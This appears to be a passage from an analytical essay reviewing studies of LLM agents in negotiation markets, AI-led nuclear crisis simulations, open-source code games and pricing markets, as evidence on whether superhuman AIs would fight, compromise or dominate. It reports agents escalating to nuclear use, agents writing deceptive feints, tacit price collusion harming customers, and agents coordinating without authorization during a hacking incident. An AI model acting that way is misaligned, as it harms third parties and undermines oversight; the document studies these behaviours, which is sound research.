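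The relative power of states also usually changes over years. The talks that produced the 1972 agreements lasted about two and a half years. An AI whose capability doubled every 120 days would become about 200 times as capable in that time. If its rival started level but doubled every 150 days, the AI would be nearly three times as capable as the rival by the end. AIs might negotiate much faster than diplomats, but they would still need time to build monitoring equipment and install it in each other's data centres.

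## How current AI systems bargain, escalate and collude

Researchers can now observe how AI systems behave when set against one another, which is more direct than comparing AIs with states. The systems in these experiments are large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text and act on written instructions. None of them is superhuman or controls anything valuable enough to fight a war over.

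Hammond distinguishes three ways dealings among AIs can go wrong. In miscoordination, agents want the same thing but fail to act together, like two people who step the same way when trying to pass each other. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate although both could gain. In collusion, agents cooperate at someone else's expense. Two superhuman AIs that peacefully divided the world would have avoided conflict, but people would have reason to call their deal collusion.

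### Do stronger agents get better terms?

Nash's solution assumes that both parties bargain equally well. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a test in which they don't. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude models buy and sell belongings for them. Each employee had $100 to spend and told Claude in a short interview what to sell, what to look for and how to negotiate. The agents then made deals without consulting anyone.

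Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. People exchanged the goods from only one all-Opus run, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

The stronger model got better prices. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. If the two models were equally good, differences this large would appear by chance about 3% of the time for sellers and 1.5% for buyers. In one case, the same broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was selling and $65 when Opus was. Some of the advantage may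 have come from finding keener trading partners, since the agents chose whom to deal with.

People with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, while people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results from the Haiku run. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or sales.

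Greater skill moved the price within the bargaining range but could not change the range. A Haiku agent could always walk away and keep the bike, because Opus had no way to take it. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about whether one system would become dominant. It provides slight evidence that AIs will compromise, since agents of unequal ability made hundreds of deals, but compromise is easy when force is impossible. It also gives a reason to worry about mergers, because a weaker AI might accept too little weight for its goals, or approve a flawed successor, and think it had done well.

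A more capable model does not always get the better deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied agents that held private information while negotiating supply contracts. The company that made a model was a better predictor of who would gain than the model's capability rank. How patient the instructions told an agent to be accounted for 90% of the variation in the split between the agents that the analysis could explain. These instructions need not match the owner's real patience, so an owner in a hurry could still use a patient agent.

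Private information is one of Fearon's main causes of war, but here it mostly caused delay. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time, but they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for an ideal bargainer, and the delay used up between 21% and 34% of the possible gains. This is again weak support for compromise, because a buyer who holds out for a third round risks only some profit, while an AI that holds out against a rival with a first-strike advantage could lose everything.

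Neither study shows whether models understand their own bargaining position. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) tested this in simulated sales, varying how good each side's alternative to a deal was and how much time pressure it faced. A party with a poor alternative should settle for less, but the models largely ignored these differences. Sellers in a weak position still opened with extremely high prices, around $235,000 for some OpenAI models. Models tended to concede more when they were strong and less when they were weak. Only GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, held out more firmly when it had the advantage.

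This habit could be dangerous among armed rivals, because an AI that still demanded half the prize after its rival had grown much stronger could provoke a war. The finding therefore supports the view that AIs of similar strength will fight, but only slightly, because an AI with superhuman strategic skill should be able to recognise its own weakness.

### Nuclear crises with AI leaders

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most detailed of the recent crisis simulations. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. Every turn, both sides declared what they intended to do and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 possible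 actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Payne found that in 95% of the games, at least one side chose tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets, or a higher option. Two of the higher options are threats, so a side could be counted without firing a nuclear weapon. Strategic nuclear threats, which put whole cities at risk, occurred in 76% of games.

Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose something short of it, and random accidents in the simulation, representing errors and unauthorised acts, escalated that choice to all-out war.

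Eight of the 30 options were concessions, including purely symbolic ones. No model chose any of them, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of actions.

| Model | Actions that matched its declared intention | Games in which it reached the tactical-use level | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
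|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 86% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 64% | 0% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 79% | 25% | 38% |

Claude's actions matched its declarations 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but it went further than it had declared 70% of the time at middle levels and 60% at high levels. Its opponents could see a record of its recent declarations and actions, but did not adapt. An AI that relied on a rival's record of keeping minor agreements could be badly wrong about whether it would keep a major one.

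Threats seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from warnings upward, and after only 18% of those at or above the tactical-use level. Payne found that threats more often led the other side to escalate in return.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than any other model's. Its highest level of escalation was typically moving nuclear weapons forward in games without a deadline, and threatening or preparing a strategic strike in games with one. This resembles a prediction from the theory of repeated games, that cooperation breaks down if both sides know when the last round will come. But the scenarios with deadlines also described graver dangers, such as the overthrow of the government, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of those dangers.

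Games between copies of the same model bear on whether similar AIs cooperate easily, as some writers expect. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings. Because 95% of the 21 games reached tactical nuclear use, this was the only one that did not. The game between two copies of Claude ended in seven turns and the one between two copies of Gemini in nine, both after rapid nuclear escalation. Similarity alone evidently does not bring restraint, although each model played itself only once and the scenarios differed.

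### The rules of the game

Payne's results support the fourth position, that AIs of comparable strength will fight, but the game's rules make that support much weaker than it looks. The side that escalated further took territory from the other, in proportion to the difference in escalation. Fighting wore down both armies, but dead citizens and ruined cities did not affect the score. In the basic model, the bargaining range is as wide as what the two sides together would lose by fighting, so a game that scores those losses at close to zero leaves almost no deals that both sides would prefer to war.

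The models saw descriptions of the actions but not their point values, so they could not calculate the best move. However, some of the descriptions also encouraged escalation. One scenario told both leaders that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate, and that hesitation meant annihilation. The two sides also could not sign a treaty with inspections or create a common enforcer. Every game had a winner, but this does not by itself show that one system becomes dominant, because the rules decided the game on points if neither side had won outright by the last turn.

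Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got different results from a different game. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) describes two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The AI players avoided war when they set their own aims and wrote their own moves, even after Red received tactical nuclear weapons that tilted the balance in its favour. When League and Dawson then told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

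The study ran each version only a few times. It also cannot show whether its results differ from Payne's because of the goals or because its players could write any move instead of choosing from a menu. It proposes a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, changing each feature separately.

The superhuman rivals are assumed to have conflicting goals, so they resemble Red in the third version more than in the first two. But Red was instructed to get its way in the dispute, which left little room for sharing. An AI that wanted as many resources as possible would still prefer a large share to a ruinous war. These few games suggest that an AI's goals can matter more than a modest change in the balance of power, and they are evidence for compromise only among AIs whose goals allow it.

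In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie (2026) blame training texts for models' failure to de-escalate. They point out that published work on nuclear strategy contains a lot about threats and resolve and much less about accepting defeat or ending a limited nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record would therefore have learned the exaggeration.

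In League and Dawson's own Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever the state of the simulated world, which they saw as a plain case of recitation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites a study in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again unchanged, changed a model's decisions. It also cites a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

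Neither the rules nor the texts can fully explain the results, because the three models behaved very differently under the same rules and had presumably been trained on many of the same books. Payne also describes an earlier study with Baptiste Alloui-Cros that recorded nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's model exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this greatly reduced its payoff. The models in that study were from an earlier generation, so some of these tendencies seem to last from one version to the next. Payne's crises still weakly support the fourth position, but they are better evidence about particular models than about AIs in general.

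### Games in which models read each other's programs

In theory, programs that can read one another's code can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) examined whether LLMs have the skills this requires. The researchers first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated game and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and informative class names, and 84% when they had also scrambled every other name in the code. Strategies that made random choices were harder to predict.

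That accuracy would be good enough for trade. Suppose an AI cooperates only with programs it judges to be cooperative, and misjudges cheats 12% of the time. With the payoffs used earlier, a program that always cheats averages

0.12 × 5 + 0.88 × 1 = 1.48,

about half the 3 that each side gets from mutual cooperation. But a 12% chance of fooling a rival would be alarmingly high if a single success brought permanent dominance. The strategies in the test were also short programs from a public library, and their authors had not written them to deceive a reader.

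In the second part, LLM agents, all using Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, wrote programs to play for them. They played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins and can profit by taking each other's. Each match had ten stages. Before writing a new program, an agent could read its opponent's program from the previous stage, and the programs could also read each other as they played. The researchers told some agents to maximise their own score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped, and ran each pairing ten times.

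The deceptive agents tried more exploits, and only they wrote feints into their code, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents. The agents told to avoid deception relied heavily on countermeasures. These results mildly favour the first position because they suggest that readable code can reduce the gains from cheating without an outside enforcer. Merging would require similar skills, since each party would have to check the successor's design, but a successor would be far harder to read than a ten-round strategy.

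It is less certain whether reading each other's code makes agents cooperate more. Every agent in these matches could do it, and none without that ability were tested for comparison. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier experiment in which AIs that learned by trial and error could see each other's strategies and still failed to settle on cooperation. The agents in these matches also all ran on the same model, which may have made their programs easier for each other to understand than a real rival's would be.

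Cooperation of this kind is not always good for people. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) considers agents that could each gain by reporting the other's misconduct. If both would do better when neither reports, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means colluding. Being able to read each other's code could help them keep that agreement as well as any other.

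### High prices without an agreement

Sellers can also collude without reading each other's code or exchanging messages. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put LLM agents in charge of pricing in simulated markets with few sellers. The agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level, although no one had told them to collude. Apparently harmless changes in the wording of their instructions greatly affected how high prices went. The same tendency appeared in auctions.

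Concern about price wars partly explained the collusion. The threat of a price war can deter a patient seller from undercutting, just as the threat of retaliation can deter a patient AI from cheating. Sellers in ordinary pricing simulations cannot destroy one another, so their collusion supports the first position only for rivals that lack a decisive attack.

LLM agents can divide a market as well as raise its prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), LLM agents ran firms that chose how much of several goods to produce, and they divided the goods among themselves. This is closer to AIs dividing up space than raising prices is, since each party leaves the other's portion alone. Both arrangements would harm those who had no part in them, such as the market's customers. The result is weak evidence that powerful AIs would compromise with each other, and it gives no reason to think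 that their compromise would protect weaker parties.

Shared training texts cannot fully account for tacit collusion. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues in which simple algorithms learned by trial and error to keep prices high, without training on any text about cartels. Hammond also lists a real-world case under collusion, the German retail petrol market. Raising prices together therefore seems the most likely of the behaviours in these experiments to appear in AIs that work very differently from today's LLMs.

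*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, concerns OpenAI agents that coordinated with one another without authorization during a hacking incident. All the agents came from one developer, so the case is evidence about cooperation among similar systems, not among rivals. It only slightly supports the third position, that AIs will merge or build a common enforcer, because these agents had no opposing goals to reconcile.

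### Borrowed goals and shared texts

Claude models haggled politely over ping-pong balls in Anthropic's office, while an earlier Claude model reached the level of strategic nuclear threats in 64% of its games in Payne's study. The difference in setting probably explains much of this contrast. A failed sale left both parties where they had started, and the employees had to face their colleagues afterwards. In the nuclear crises, backing down meant losing in a dramatic story about national survival. Low stakes make agreement look easier than it would be for superhuman rivals, and role-played crises can make war look more likely. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which uses LLM agents to test theories of international relations, accordingly does not try to show that the agents behave like states.

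The agents also took their goals from their instructions and kept them only as long as the exercise lasted. A more patient agent has more to lose from retaliation but also more to gain from permanent dominance, so it is hard to say even in which direction lasting goals would change the results. An AI that could rewrite itself or build a successor would have options that none of these games offered, including the merger that the third position predicts.

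Shared training may matter most for rivals from different companies. Their models learn from many of the same books and websites, including explanations of tit for tat and how to split a sum fairly. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the Coin Game partly because strategies for the prisoner's dilemma are so familiar. Common texts could help superhuman AIs agree by giving them the focal points that Goldstein fears people and AIs would lack. AIs that learned mainly from their own experience might lack that help.
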